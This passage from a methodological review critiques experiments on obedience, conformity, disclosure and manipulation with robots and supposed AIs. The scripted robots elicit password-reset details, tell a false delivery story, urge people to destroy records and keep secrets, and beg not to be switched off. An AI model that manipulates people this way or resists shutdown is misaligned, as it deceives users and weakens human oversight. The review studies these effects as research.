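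The participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their first answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. The robot had told them that it could process such images but might be wrong. They got no feedback that would have shown its advice was worthless, although its disagreeing with them half the time might have made them suspicious. The experiments therefore mostly show that unsure people will rely on a machine whose record they don't know. Participants were somewhat harder to sway when they had first identified a target as civilian, which suggests that bad advice to kill may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

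### Orders people would rather refuse

Participants who take advice may simply think it is good. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a robot can get people to do something they don't want to do. Participants at the University of Manitoba had to change the endings of image file names from .jpg to .png by hand, a job that almost anyone would want to stop. The first batch had ten files, and later batches had up to 5,000.

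Participants could quit at any time, but if they protested, an experimenter called Jim urged them to continue, as in Milgram's obedience experiments. Jim was either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat or a Nao, a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice. With the human, 86 percent of participants worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent with the robot.

A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures, using both prepared and on-the-fly responses, according to the paper as quoted in UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014). The researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which it signalled with a blinking light on its chest. This gave the operator time to react. The researchers also said that they were helping the engineering department test a robot with highly advanced artificial intelligence. This explanation was meant to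 reduce suspicion, but it also gave participants a reason to continue that had little to do with the robot's authority, since they might have thought they were helping with the test.

Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that some participants saw through the cover story and realised that somebody was controlling the robot from another room. The 46 percent may therefore include people who thought they were defying, or obeying, a person. Vice also reports that 76 percent considered the robot a legitimate authority, though they found it difficult to explain why. Cormier's team concluded that the robot had an authoritative social presence, but noted that people may interpret an odd order as a malfunction or attribute the robot's authority to a person behind it.

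The Manitoba group then tested whether the robot's body or perceived autonomy affected obedience. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young used robots with different bodies, and compared a robot that participants believed was autonomous with one presented as remote-controlled. Of 32 participants, 44 percent obeyed. In a fuller report by Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, obedience was 46 percent for the humanoid, 38 percent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 percent for a machine resembling a computer server. They found no effect of body or perceived autonomy, and suggested that how much authority people think the robot has matters more. But with so few people per robot, the experiments could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

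A later Polish study, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), replicated and extended the design and found a smaller gap between human and machine. In it, 63 percent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human. People working under the robot were also slower and less effective. Counting only those who quit would not have shown this, because a participant can stay for 80 minutes and do very little work.

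*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) found no gap in obedience between a human and a robot in an experiment closer to Milgram's original. Either a professor or a robot told people to give electric shocks to somebody in the next room. There were 20 people in each group, and about 90 percent followed every instruction. When nearly everybody obeys both, a study of this size has little chance of finding a difference between them. Surprisingly, people obeyed a robot more readily when it told them to hurt someone than when it told them to rename files. This may be because a short procedure with a clear script leaves less time to get fed up than 80 minutes of clerical work.

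### A robot with a famous face

Aroyo, Kyohei and colleagues (2018), in *Will People Morally Crack Under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, tested whether a robot could take on the authority of a particular person. Their android looked exactly like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous Japanese roboticist and one of the paper's co-authors. According to Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, participants watched videos and read articles about Ishiguro's achievements days before the session. When they arrived, an experimenter asked them to assess how well the android taught, told them not to take photographs or go behind a black curtain, and left them alone with it.

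The android made 14 requests. It began by asking the participant to sit down and pour some water, and later asked for 30 push-ups. It then asked for a pack of cards from another professor's box, and for a selfie, although signs on the walls forbade photographs. Finally it admitted that it was not supposed to have done any of this, and asked the participant to go behind the curtain, log in to a computer, delete the recordings, shred a folder marked as confidential and keep it all secret. If the participant refused a request, the android repeated it with a reason, and then begged.

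The operator watched through cameras and chose each of the android's sentences, while software moved its mouth, eyelids and neck. The requests were planned, but the operator could also respond to remarks that strayed from the plan. Participants scored 1 for obeying a request at once, 0.66 if the android had to ask twice, 0.33 if it had to ask three times and 0 if they never obeyed. Among the 16 people in the analysis, the average score was 0.90 for requests that the group considered socially appropriate and 0.75 for the seven that it considered inappropriate.

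Aroyo also sorted the requests by each person's own judgement, because people disagreed about which were inappropriate. Some minded the warm-up exercises, while most thought the forbidden selfie was fine. The scores were then 89 and 82 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Aroyo concluded that people obeyed inappropriate requests as much as appropriate ones, but only 15 people remained in this comparison, too few to establish that.

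A more serious problem is that participants rated the requests only after the experimenter had revealed the real purpose of the study. Someone who had shredded the folder without much thought might well have called the request inappropriate after learning that it was a test of obedience. Many participants reported having had doubts at the time, particularly once the android sent them behind the curtain, but these reports were also recollections.

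Aroyo suggests that the android's role as a teacher and its resemblance to Ishiguro may both have mattered. Some participants wanted to help it or felt a relationship with it, and a few said they could blame it if anything went wrong. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations. Aroyo proposes repeating it with a robot that does not resemble a specific person.

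### When the machine gives reasons

A more capable AI would presumably give reasons for its recommendations. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* compared a supposed AI that gave reasons for its answers to moral dilemmas with one that gave only verdicts. An operator following a script played the recorded answers. Yana Venerina and six colleagues ran the experiment at the Neuroscience Laboratory of Sberbank, a large Russian bank that also develops AI. They declare no conflicts of interest.

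The 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas, most of which weighed several people's lives against one. In one, a man on a footbridge can save five people from a runaway railway wagon by pushing a stranger into its path. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's opinion. The other participants formed three groups of about 40. One heard the AI's verdicts, another heard them with a sentence or two of justification, and the third joined a video call with six confederates who all gave the same answer. The video call recreated Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against generally accepted moral views.

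The team measured conformity with an index and wrote that lower values meant more conformity. The averages were 1.56 for the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority was 0.22 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The team concluded that an AI that explains itself can influence moral judgements about as much as a human majority.

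The index is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The team defines it as the average distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers derived from the control group. But they wrote the script to contradict the control group, so anyone who followed it should have moved away from those answers and scored higher. For example, suppose the control group rated pushing the stranger at 2, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary), and the script implied a 4. A participant who followed the script and answered 4 would be two points from the control group, while one who ignored the machine and answered 2 would be zero points away.

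Under the team's stated definition, the averages mean that the AI that gave no reasons had the most influence and the human majority had the least. Perhaps the team used the control group only to work out what the opposite answers would be, and measured distance from those. Lower values would then mean more conformity, as the team says, but that doesn't match the stated definition.

The team names a simpler measure as its primary behavioural indicator, the share of the 12 critical dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the script, but reports the index instead. The methods describe the decisions as yes-or-no choices. If the team had coded those as 0 and 1, no average distance could exceed 1, so the index probably comes from the five-point scale. The script's moral position is also unclear. The team describes the script's answers as deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules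 rather than count lives, yet one of the two sample justifications favours an option because it "preserves more lives".

Interviews with 57 participants support the team's reading. People who had heard only verdicts called the AI a soulless machine or assumed its makers had not finished training it. People who had heard its reasons described it as well informed about ethics and treated it as a guide. The team offers these interviews as illustrations, not a systematic analysis. The conclusion that reasons increased conformity is probably right, but the figure of 0.80 is unsuitable for forecasts until the team clarifies the index or publishes the simpler measure.

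The comparison with the human majority is also uneven because the six confederates, unlike the AI, gave no reasons. A single person reading out the AI's justifications would have been a better match. The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the AI and the majority were equally influential. Given the reported standard error, the true difference could plausibly be as large as the one found between the two AI groups.

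In the human group, 56 percent of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they then wrote down, compared with 2.6 percent for the reasoning AI and 0.8 percent for the AI that gave no reasons. The team infers that participants went along with the human group only outwardly, whereas the reasoning AI changed their minds. The first inference is convincing, but the second is less so, because participants who ignored the AI would also say and write the same answer, and the mismatch was lowest for the AI that supposedly had the least influence.

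If the reasons did change participants' minds, the participants may have been judging the argument for themselves rather than deferring to the AI. Researchers could separate the effect of the argument from that of its source by giving other participants the same justifications in writing, with no mention of AI. The paper also doesn't report how many participants were suspicious, so it is unclear how many believed that an AI was speaking.

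### Obeying the machine or the experimenter

A reader commenting on Schneier's article suggested that participants may have seen the fire robot as representing the person who told them to follow it. This objection applies to nearly all of these experiments. Participants have agreed to help a researcher, and the researcher has introduced the machine, so following its instructions seems like part of the job. They may also assume that a university would not let them come to harm, in which case they would see no risk in following a bad robot through smoke.

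In the Georgia Tech experiment's best-known result, people who had seen the robot fail were just as willing to follow it as those who had not. This is what the objection predicts, because the robot's record should not have mattered if people followed it because the experimenters seemed to want them to, or because they felt safe. If they had followed it because they trusted its abilities, seeing it fail should have made them less willing. But some people hesitated when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, even though the experimenters' authority had not changed. So they were paying some attention to the robot's competence, at least once its mistakes became hard to ignore.

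In the Manitoba experiment, the human and the robot represented the same laboratory, so the laboratory's authority alone cannot explain why 86 percent of participants obeyed with the human in charge and 46 percent with the robot. The 46 percent may still have been obeying the laboratory, with the robot as a less effective messenger. Several participants looked nervous or guilty when the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher, and one begged it not to tell him. The experiment had no group that received the same urgings as text on a screen, with no robot in the room. If 40 percent of such a group had also kept going, the robot would have added very little.

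Aroyo's experiment addresses the objection more directly, because the android told people to break the experimenter's rules. Most did, and 56 percent then kept the android's secret when the experimenter questioned them. They can hardly have been obeying the experimenter. But the android had the face of a famous professor who headed a department, and participants may have felt that he outranked the person who had set the rules. They may also have doubted that anybody would leave a stranger with irreplaceable files and a shredder.

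In the drone experiments, people changed their answers at least as often online, without an experimenter in the room, as they did in the laboratory. This counts against the idea that they changed their answers because somebody was watching, although the two samples also differed in other ways, such as age. It does not rule out that they did so because they assumed the experiment was safe, since nobody was going to die and participants received a fixed payment or course credit. Paying them for each correct answer would have given them something to lose by following bad advice.

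Venerina's two AI groups had the same cover story, setting and synthetic voice, and differed only in whether the AI gave reasons. General obedience to the experimenter should affect both groups equally, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them. This is a strength of the design, despite the problems with the index. But the comparison isolates only the effect of giving reasons, and does not show how much of the influence common to both groups came from the AI.

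Researchers could vary both the source of an instruction and whether the experimenter endorses it. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who follow directions to an unfamiliar exit.

| Source of the directions | Experimenter says to follow them | Experimenter says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 70 | 40 |
| Printed sign | 60 | 15 |

When the experimenter endorses the guide, 70 percent of people follow a robot in a fire and 60 percent follow a piece of cardboard, so the robot adds only 10 percentage points. Researchers who tested only the endorsed robot would conclude that 70 percent of people trust robots in a fire. Without an endorsement, far fewer people follow the robot, but it adds 25 points.

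Which column is the better basis for a forecast depends on how people will encounter the AI. A hospital that installs an AI and tells its nurses to use it is endorsing the AI much as an experimenter does, and the nurses may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it. A forecast of their behavior should therefore include their obedience to the hospital. People who ask an unfamiliar chatbot for medical advice at home have no such endorsement, so a study in which a researcher introduces the machine will probably overestimate how readily they follow its advice.

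## Experiments on disclosure, attachment and manipulation

Obedience experiments measure whether people do what a machine tells them. People can also confide in a machine, do it favours or feel sorry for it, and anyone who controls the machine could exploit these responses. Researchers have studied confiding mostly with conversational programs, and favours and sympathy mostly with robots.

### Who people think is listening

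In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues published an experiment on whether people are more open when they think they are talking only to a computer. *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the same year, appears to report the same experiment. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. SimSensei, an animated interviewer, asked each participant aloud about their background, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about cheerful topics, such as what they were proudest of.

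The researchers told some participants that SimSensei was an AI, and others that it was a puppet controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Independently of what they told participants, they had a hidden operator choose SimSensei's questions, nods and sympathetic remarks from a fixed library in some sessions, and had software do so in the rest.

This design separates the effect of what people believe from the effect of how the interviewer behaves. If people disclose less to a human interviewer than to a program, the cause could be the interviewer's replies or the knowledge that they come from a person. In the SimSensei experiment, the team told some participants that a person controlled the interviewer and others that a program did. Both groups had a mixture of human-controlled and automated interviews, so a difference between the groups should come from belief.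 This only works if the operators don't know what a participant has been told, since they might otherwise act more like a machine for people who expect one. The team discarded 21 sessions in which the operator found out.

People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person was in control (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6), and they did less to present themselves in a flattering light. Whether a person or software was really in control made no significant difference to either measure. Both effects of belief were modest, at about 0.39 standard deviations for fear and 0.37 for flattering self-presentation. The paper gives 0.75 for fear, but its test statistic implies the lower figure.

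Like many Wizard-of-Oz studies, the experiment also has a problem with exclusions. After the interview, the team asked participants whether a computer or a human had controlled SimSensei, and dropped those whose answer contradicted what they had been told. Judging by the totals, this removed between 55 and 64 people, at least a quarter of those who remained after the 21 discarded sessions. If people who felt at ease were more likely to conclude that the supposed human operator was really a computer, dropping them exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

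These scores measure how people felt rather than how much they revealed. For the journal article, Lucas's team also had observers rate how willing participants were to disclose. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people spoke more honestly and openly when they believed they were talking only to the computer.

However, telling participants that a human was the operator also meant telling them that a stranger was watching. One participant complained about the people next door: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Lucas told USC Today that the result reflected the difference between what people will admit in person and anonymously. The finding may therefore have more to do with privacy than with machines. People might be less candid with a future AI if they know that its maker stores their conversations and that employees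 can read them.

### The same person under two labels

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that chatbots could not yet respond well to people's troubles, so participants always chatted with a human. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Within each group, some people discussed their feelings about a problem and others described their schedule for the day.

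Participants who discussed their feelings felt happier, more optimistic and better understood afterward than those who described their schedule. They benefited equally whether they thought their partner was a person or a chatbot, and disclosed as much to both. A person wrote every reply, so a chatbot's clumsier answers could not have caused a difference between the "person" and "chatbot" labels.

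This seems to conflict with the SimSensei result, but the experiment was small. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on a companion chatbot, gives its sample as 98 people. If the researchers divided them evenly between the two labels, they would have detected an effect of 0.37 standard deviations slightly less than half the time. The settings also differed, since Ho's participants typed to a partner they could not see, and neither label told them someone was watching through a camera.

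Later studies have mostly not found that people confide more in machines. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, found no difference in the self-reported intimacy of disclosures to a chatbot and to a human. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), 373 people discussed their health with a chatbot, with a human through a computer, or with a human face to face. The amount they disclosed did not differ significantly before the researchers adjusted for age and gender.

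The same study also found that people now mistake humans for machines. Asked how far they agreed that they had been chatting with a machine, participants who had used the chatbot averaged 5.9, those who had typed to a human 5.1, and those who had met a human in person 3.1. Researchers can no longer assume that participants will believe them when they say a partner is human. In PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, most of the 22 participants suspected that the supposed human was a bot, yet they still shared more with it. Participants also doubt claims that a machine is autonomous. *Personally speaking* (2026) reports a study of disclosure to a hidden operator in which only 13 of 27 participants counted as naive about the set-up.

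Ho's result applies to a real chatbot only if its replies are as good as a person's, which language models have made far more plausible. The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* describes an experiment in which German students had 15-minute text conversations using replies prepared in advance by people or by a language model from Google. The researchers varied the label separately from the source of the replies, as Gratch's team had done. The model's replies created more closeness than people's did, but only when participants thought a human had written them. The label may matter more for how close people feel to a partner than for how much they disclose.

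### A robot that follows a con artist's method

None of these disclosures is evidence of manipulation, since a person can have good reasons to confide in a machine. To measure manipulation, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same request without the deception or pressure. The difference in compliance between the groups is the effect of the manipulation. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether people complied because a robot lied to them or because they were polite or curious, or would have agreed anyway.

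In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a plan to manipulate participants. Social engineering is tricking people into giving away information or access. The former hacker Kevin Mitnick described it as researching a target, building trust and then exploiting it. The robot, iCub, was a humanoid with big eyes and a soft face. Participants judged it to be about 11 or 12 years old.

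Aroyo told 61 people in Italy that they would win €7.50 if they found five hidden eggs within 20 minutes. Before the hunt, the robot iCub surprised them with a few minutes of small talk. Between jokes, it asked for their full name, date of birth, boss's name, pet's name and Facebook username. Many of the questions resembled those that banks and websites use to reset passwords. A hidden experimenter chose when the robot said each scripted line in this conversation, but the robot ran the hunt on its own. Ninety-two percent of participants answered every question.

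During the hunt, iCub gave accurate hints about where the eggs were. The 37 people who found all five then got an unexpected chance to double their money by finding a sixth egg in their remaining time plus three minutes. If they failed, they would lose it all. iCub said it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, even those who had scored as highly risk-averse, and 16 found the egg. Aroyo paid everyone €15 afterwards.

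The robot deceived people about why it was asking personal questions, but it is unclear whether the deception made them answer. Participants rated the intrusiveness of the questions at only 2.4 out of 7. They had also signed a consent form that promised to protect their data, and might have given the same answers on an ordinary registration form. Five people said they felt more open because they thought a machine could not have ulterior motives or prejudge them. A social engineer could exploit this mistaken belief, but Aroyo did not give other participants the questions on paper, so the experiment cannot show how much the belief affected people's answers.

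The gamble is also weak evidence that the robot exploited trust. Nobody refused it, so there is no way to tell whether people who trusted iCub more were more likely to accept. About 62 percent said afterwards that iCub had influenced them, and 24 percent said it had not. But the offer was tempting in itself, because people were enjoying the game and every hint so far had been correct. Based on the success rate of 16 in 37, gambling was worth about €6.49 on average, compared with €7.50 for stopping, but participants could not have known the odds.

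The winners also accepted the gamble quickly, on average about a second before iCub had finished speaking. The text also appeared on a screen, so they may already have read its encouragement, but their speed looks more like eagerness than giving in to persuasion. Aroyo could have tested the robot's influence by having it advise half of the winners to keep their money. If that half had gambled as often as the others, its advice would have made no difference.

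People who lost the gamble rated their rapport with iCub higher after the game than before, while the winners' ratings did not change significantly. Aroyo suggests that the losers felt sympathy for a childlike partner who had lost with them. The groups were small and not random, so this is weak evidence, but it would be worrying if people grew fonder of a machine after its advice had cost them money.

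### Cookies at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) ruled out obedience to the experimenter as an explanation by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories on evenings in March 2016. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose what it said from a few prepared lines. When somebody approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?"

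In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. Signs on the doors warned residents not to let others follow them in, and students had received an email about thieves doing this less than a week before. The team ran 72 trials with 108 people, and the robot got through the door this often:

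| Request | People on their own | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Let the cookie robot in | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, but people can open a door for a robot without trusting it. Holding a door is ordinary courtesy, especially for a robot that can't open it. Some people were curious, and one student admitted she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Groups often laughed at the robot and talked about how cool it was.

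Asking to be let out was a sensible comparison, because a robot leaving a building poses little threat to the people inside. If people were worried about security, they should have been more willing to let the robot out than in. Among people on their own, 4 of 10 (40 percent) let it out and 3 of 16 (19 percent) let it in. The difference was not statistically significant, and Booth's team concluded that people were equally likely to do either. With so few people, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the result suggests that people took some notice of security.

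The cookie experiment provides the best evidence of manipulation in any of these robot experiments. The robot and the door were the same, but a false story about delivering cookies raised the share of lone students who let the robot in from 19 to 76 percent. Interviews suggest this was because the story gave the robot a clear purpose, as many people had not known what the plain robot was for, while almost everyone believed the other was delivering cookies. A true explanation might have worked just as well, but the false one was still manipulative. People respond in the same way to a true reason and a false one that they believe, so researchers cannot identify manipulation from participants' behaviour alone and also need to know whether the machine's claims were true.

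Booth's most alarming figure is less convincing. In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they let it through anyway. But the interviewers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question encouraged people to mention even fears that had barely crossed their minds. Asking everyone the same question would have been fairer.

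Researchers could separate politeness from trust in robots by having a human stranger make the same request. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. If students admit human strangers just as readily, the danger is their habit of holding doors open rather than too much trust in robots. The team could test for curiosity by leaving the robot in the courtyard for a month before it asks for anything. Students who helped because it was new should lose interest by then, while those who believed the delivery story should still let it in.

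### Robots that plead

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, tested an appeal to sympathy. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes making a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a humanoid robot. The researchers told them that they were testing a new algorithm, and that the instructor would be on another floor, checking a data transfer, and could not see or hear them. In fact, the experimenter was controlling the session from a separate room.

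Participants could then choose whether to switch the robot off. With some it stayed silent, but with 43 it begged them not to, saying it was afraid it would never come back on. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, according to Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot*, whose headline quotes one participant who "somehow felt sorry for him". Participants were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected than when it stayed silent.

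The comparison with the silent robot shows that people did not leave the robot on merely because they had enjoyed its company or disliked pressing the button. But the objection combined a request with a claim to be afraid. Some people may have left the robot on because it had asked them to, just as they might leave a computer on if it displayed a message asking them not to turn it off during an update. Others may have wondered what the robot would do next, or suspected the objection was a sign of a fault they shouldn't interfere with.

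A better comparison would be a robot that asks to stay on without mentioning fear, for example because it has not finished saving data. If 13 of 43 people left that robot on too, the emotional appeal would have added nothing. Participants should also have to give something up to leave the robot on, such as €2 or 20 minutes spent waiting. Otherwise, even a slight wish to be polite is enough reason to leave it on, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would sacrifice anything they value for a machine that claims to suffer.

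People who heard the robot's objection hesitated longest if it had previously behaved like a machine, perhaps because the objection surprised them more. The team had expected the most reluctance after a sociable conversation, in which the robot talked about itself and joked. Hesitation is therefore a poor measure of attachment, because someone can hesitate out of affection or confusion. Still, people found the sociable robot more likeable, and those who liked the robot more found the decision more stressful.

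Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, studied children's reactions to a robot's distress. Ninety children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An adult then interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, despite its protests that this was unfair and that it was scared. In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but that people could buy and sell it and that it had no right to vote or be paid. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as a social and moral being.

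Robovie made its appeal to the adult, so the experiment measured the children's judgements rather than whether they gave in to the robot. Politeness might explain some of what they told the interviewer, especially as the robot had just been friendly to them. All of the children saw Robovie protest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the protest from that of the friendly conversation before it. Showing some children a Robovie that went quietly into the closet would have separated the two. With another group, the robot could have refused to let a child leave, or asked for a favour, to test whether sympathy changed what children did as well as what they said. Either version would still have raised the question of whether researchers should distress children in this way.

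### What a single session leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted from a few minutes to about half an hour. Novelty can make people more compliant at first, while friendship and dependence take longer to develop. In *You Go First*, a hidden-operator study of 86 people, preliminary results showed no significant effect of having a chatbot reveal things about itself to encourage friendship. People might still become attached to an AI they talked to every evening for a year.

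An effect may even reverse over time. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people talking to a virtual human became more concerned over time with giving socially acceptable answers, while people using a text-based system became less concerned. If patients begin to treat an animated interviewer as someone whose opinion matters, the candour that SimSensei encouraged in a single interview could fade over repeated ones.

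Interviews with long-term users suggest that attachment builds gradually. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 18 users of the companion chatbot Replika, whose relationships with it began superficially and became more emotional as they came to trust it and told it more. Another study, of 14 existing users, described risks of addiction and harm to relationships with other people. Both samples are small, and studies of existing users are likely to miss people who tried Replika and lost interest. To find out how common such attachment is, researchers would have to follow people from their first conversation, including those who stop using the chatbot.

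A machine in a long relationship with someone can also plead repeatedly. About 30 percent of Horstmann's participants left the robot on after one plea. If the robot pleaded on ten occasions, and the same 30 percent of people always gave in while the rest never did, the share who gave in at least once would still be 30 percent. It would be 97 percent if everyone had an independent 30 percent chance of giving in each time. One session cannot distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show how many people are at risk from repeated pleas.

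Hidden operators are badly suited to studying how people respond to an AI over a long relationship. A person cannot easily play the same companion for months, answer at any hour and remember everything the participant has said. The operator also used the same library of sympathetic remarks for everyone who talked to SimSensei, whereas an AI that someone has confided in for a year could learn which appeal works best on that person.

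## Comparing a hidden operator with a working system

Once a working system exists, researchers can check how well a hidden operator stood in for it, but only if they change one thing at a time. Suppose one group talks to a person posing as a machine, while another talks to a real machine that keeps mishearing them. If the second group is less trusting, the mishearing may be the cause, or the first group may have guessed that they were talking to a person.

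Two designs separate these explanations. Researchers can keep participants' beliefs the same and change whether a hidden person or the working system runs the machine, which shows whether the operator behaves enough like the real system. Or they can keep the machine's behaviour the same and change what participants believe, which shows how much it matters if the cover story fails. The SimSensei experiment on disclosure did both at once, which is unusual.

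### Same belief, different operator

*Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) analysed recordings of students talking to a computer physics tutor at the University of Pittsburgh. The tutor showed its questions on a screen and read them aloud in a synthetic voice, and students answered by speaking. For 21 students, a hidden person marked each answer right or wrong. For another 25, software recognised the speech and marked the answers. The comparison is unusually clean because the hidden person did so little. Nobody told the students when a person was involved.

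The software agreed with a human marker on 87 percent of answers, and 72 percent of its mistakes were right answers that it marked wrong. It could therefore give students a remedial exercise on something they had just explained correctly. Thomason and Litman compared the answers to each question separately to stop these extra exercises from distorting the results.

Students tended to be more curt when the software marked their answers. When the tutor asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the hidden operator said "they are opposite" and three said just "opposite". With the software, two gave the full sentence and eight the single word. Some students also began speaking slowly, loudly and very clearly, and one took almost four seconds to say "yes". Thomason and Litman suspect that students lost confidence in a tutor that misjudged them. If so, the difference should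 grow during a session, but they had not yet tested this.

The paper's main figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Questions on which at least one feature of students' speech differed between the two versions accounted for about 67 percent of all answers. But the researchers tested 79 features per question, and about four of those would differ by chance at the usual significance threshold. They discarded any feature that also differed between two randomly formed groups, which removes few false positives because different features differ by chance in each comparison.

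The direction of the differences is better evidence. Pronoun use differed on ten questions, and on all ten, students used more pronouns with the operator. Chance differences should go both ways. On 21 of 97 questions, a simple program could also tell from the answers which version a student had used, when chance would produce about five such questions. However, the students came from two separate experiments, so one group may just have been more talkative.

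The change in speech can matter to engineers who train software on recordings from hidden-operator sessions. In *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, Drummond and Litman studied how switching from an operator to an automated tutor affected the performance of software that detects students' emotions. According to Thomason and Litman, a small set of recordings from the automated version was better for training than a large set from the operator's version.

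The operator has a much larger role in a study of ERICA, a Japanese android with a human-like face. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compares sessions in which a hidden person spoke for ERICA with sessions in which it ran on its own. In some sessions, a participant talked about food, travel or the pandemic for five to eight minutes while ERICA acted as a sympathetic listener. In others, ERICA conducted a practice job interview. The researchers split participants' speech wherever there was a pause of at least a fifth of a second, then counted how many of the segments contained laughter, fillers such as "um", or backchannels, which are sounds like "uh-huh" that show someone is listening.

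| | Hidden operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **Listening sessions** | 109 | 100 |
| Segments with laughter | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Segments with backchannels | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Segments with fillers | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| **Job interviews** | 29 | 44 |
| Segments with laughter | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Segments with backchannels | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Segments with fillers | 30.1% | 46.1% |

People laughed more and gave more signs of listening when a hidden operator spoke for ERICA than when the working system did. But with the operator, they used more fillers in the listening sessions and far fewer in the interviews. The length of their segments also changed in opposite directions in the two tasks. Researchers therefore can't work out a correction for the hidden operator in one task and apply it to another.

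It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the operator's choices. Operators spoke into a microphone and ERICA played their natural voices, whereas the software used a synthetic one. People may laugh more readily with a human voice, whatever it says. The team also collected the recordings over several years, and circumstances changed in that time. The statistical tests treat every segment as independent, although each listening session with an operator produced about 217 of them. One person who laughs a lot can therefore count many times, and the very small p-values in the paper make the differences look more certain than they are.

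Elmers and colleagues also trained software to tell from a single segment whether the participant was talking to an operator. For speakers who were not in the training data, the best model was right 71 percent of the time in the listening sessions, compared with 64 percent for always giving the same answer. In the interviews, the figures were 69 and 51 percent. The models relied mainly on pitch and loudness. People may speak more loudly to a machine, as the physics students did, but a different microphone position would also change the recorded loudness.

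A comparison like this also goes out of date. It measures the gap between an operator and the particular software ERICA used, and a better conversational system could close or reverse that gap.

In language teaching, a very simple program has already done about as well as a hidden operator at choosing what to say. Engwall, Lopes and Cumbal (2022), in *Is a Wizard-of-Oz Required for Robot-Led Conversation Practice...*, studied a robot head that leads small talk between pairs of adults learning Swedish. They ran speech recognition on recordings of earlier sessions with a hidden operator. The recognizer had a word error rate of 41 percent, and a person reading the transcripts could not fully understand 42 percent of the learners' remarks.

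The original operator then chose the robot's lines again from a short menu, using only these transcripts. A statistical program also chose lines, based only on which lines the operator had tended to pick next in other conversations, and not on anything the learners had said. The operator judged 83 percent of the lines chosen from transcripts to be adequate, and 87 percent of the program's. Only 4 percent of each were unacceptable. Lines picked at random were adequate 44 percent of the time, which shows how easy it was to pick an adequate line from the menu.

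The program's success is good evidence that small talk with language learners is predictable, but weaker evidence that learners would respond to the program as they did to the operator, because none of them talked to it. Each of its lines had to fit a conversation that the operator had already steered, and the operator, whose habits the program had copied, judged the results. In a live session, a learner whose question the robot ignored might have been discouraged from asking another. To compare how people react to an operator and a program, researchers have to let them talk to both.

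### Same behaviour, different belief

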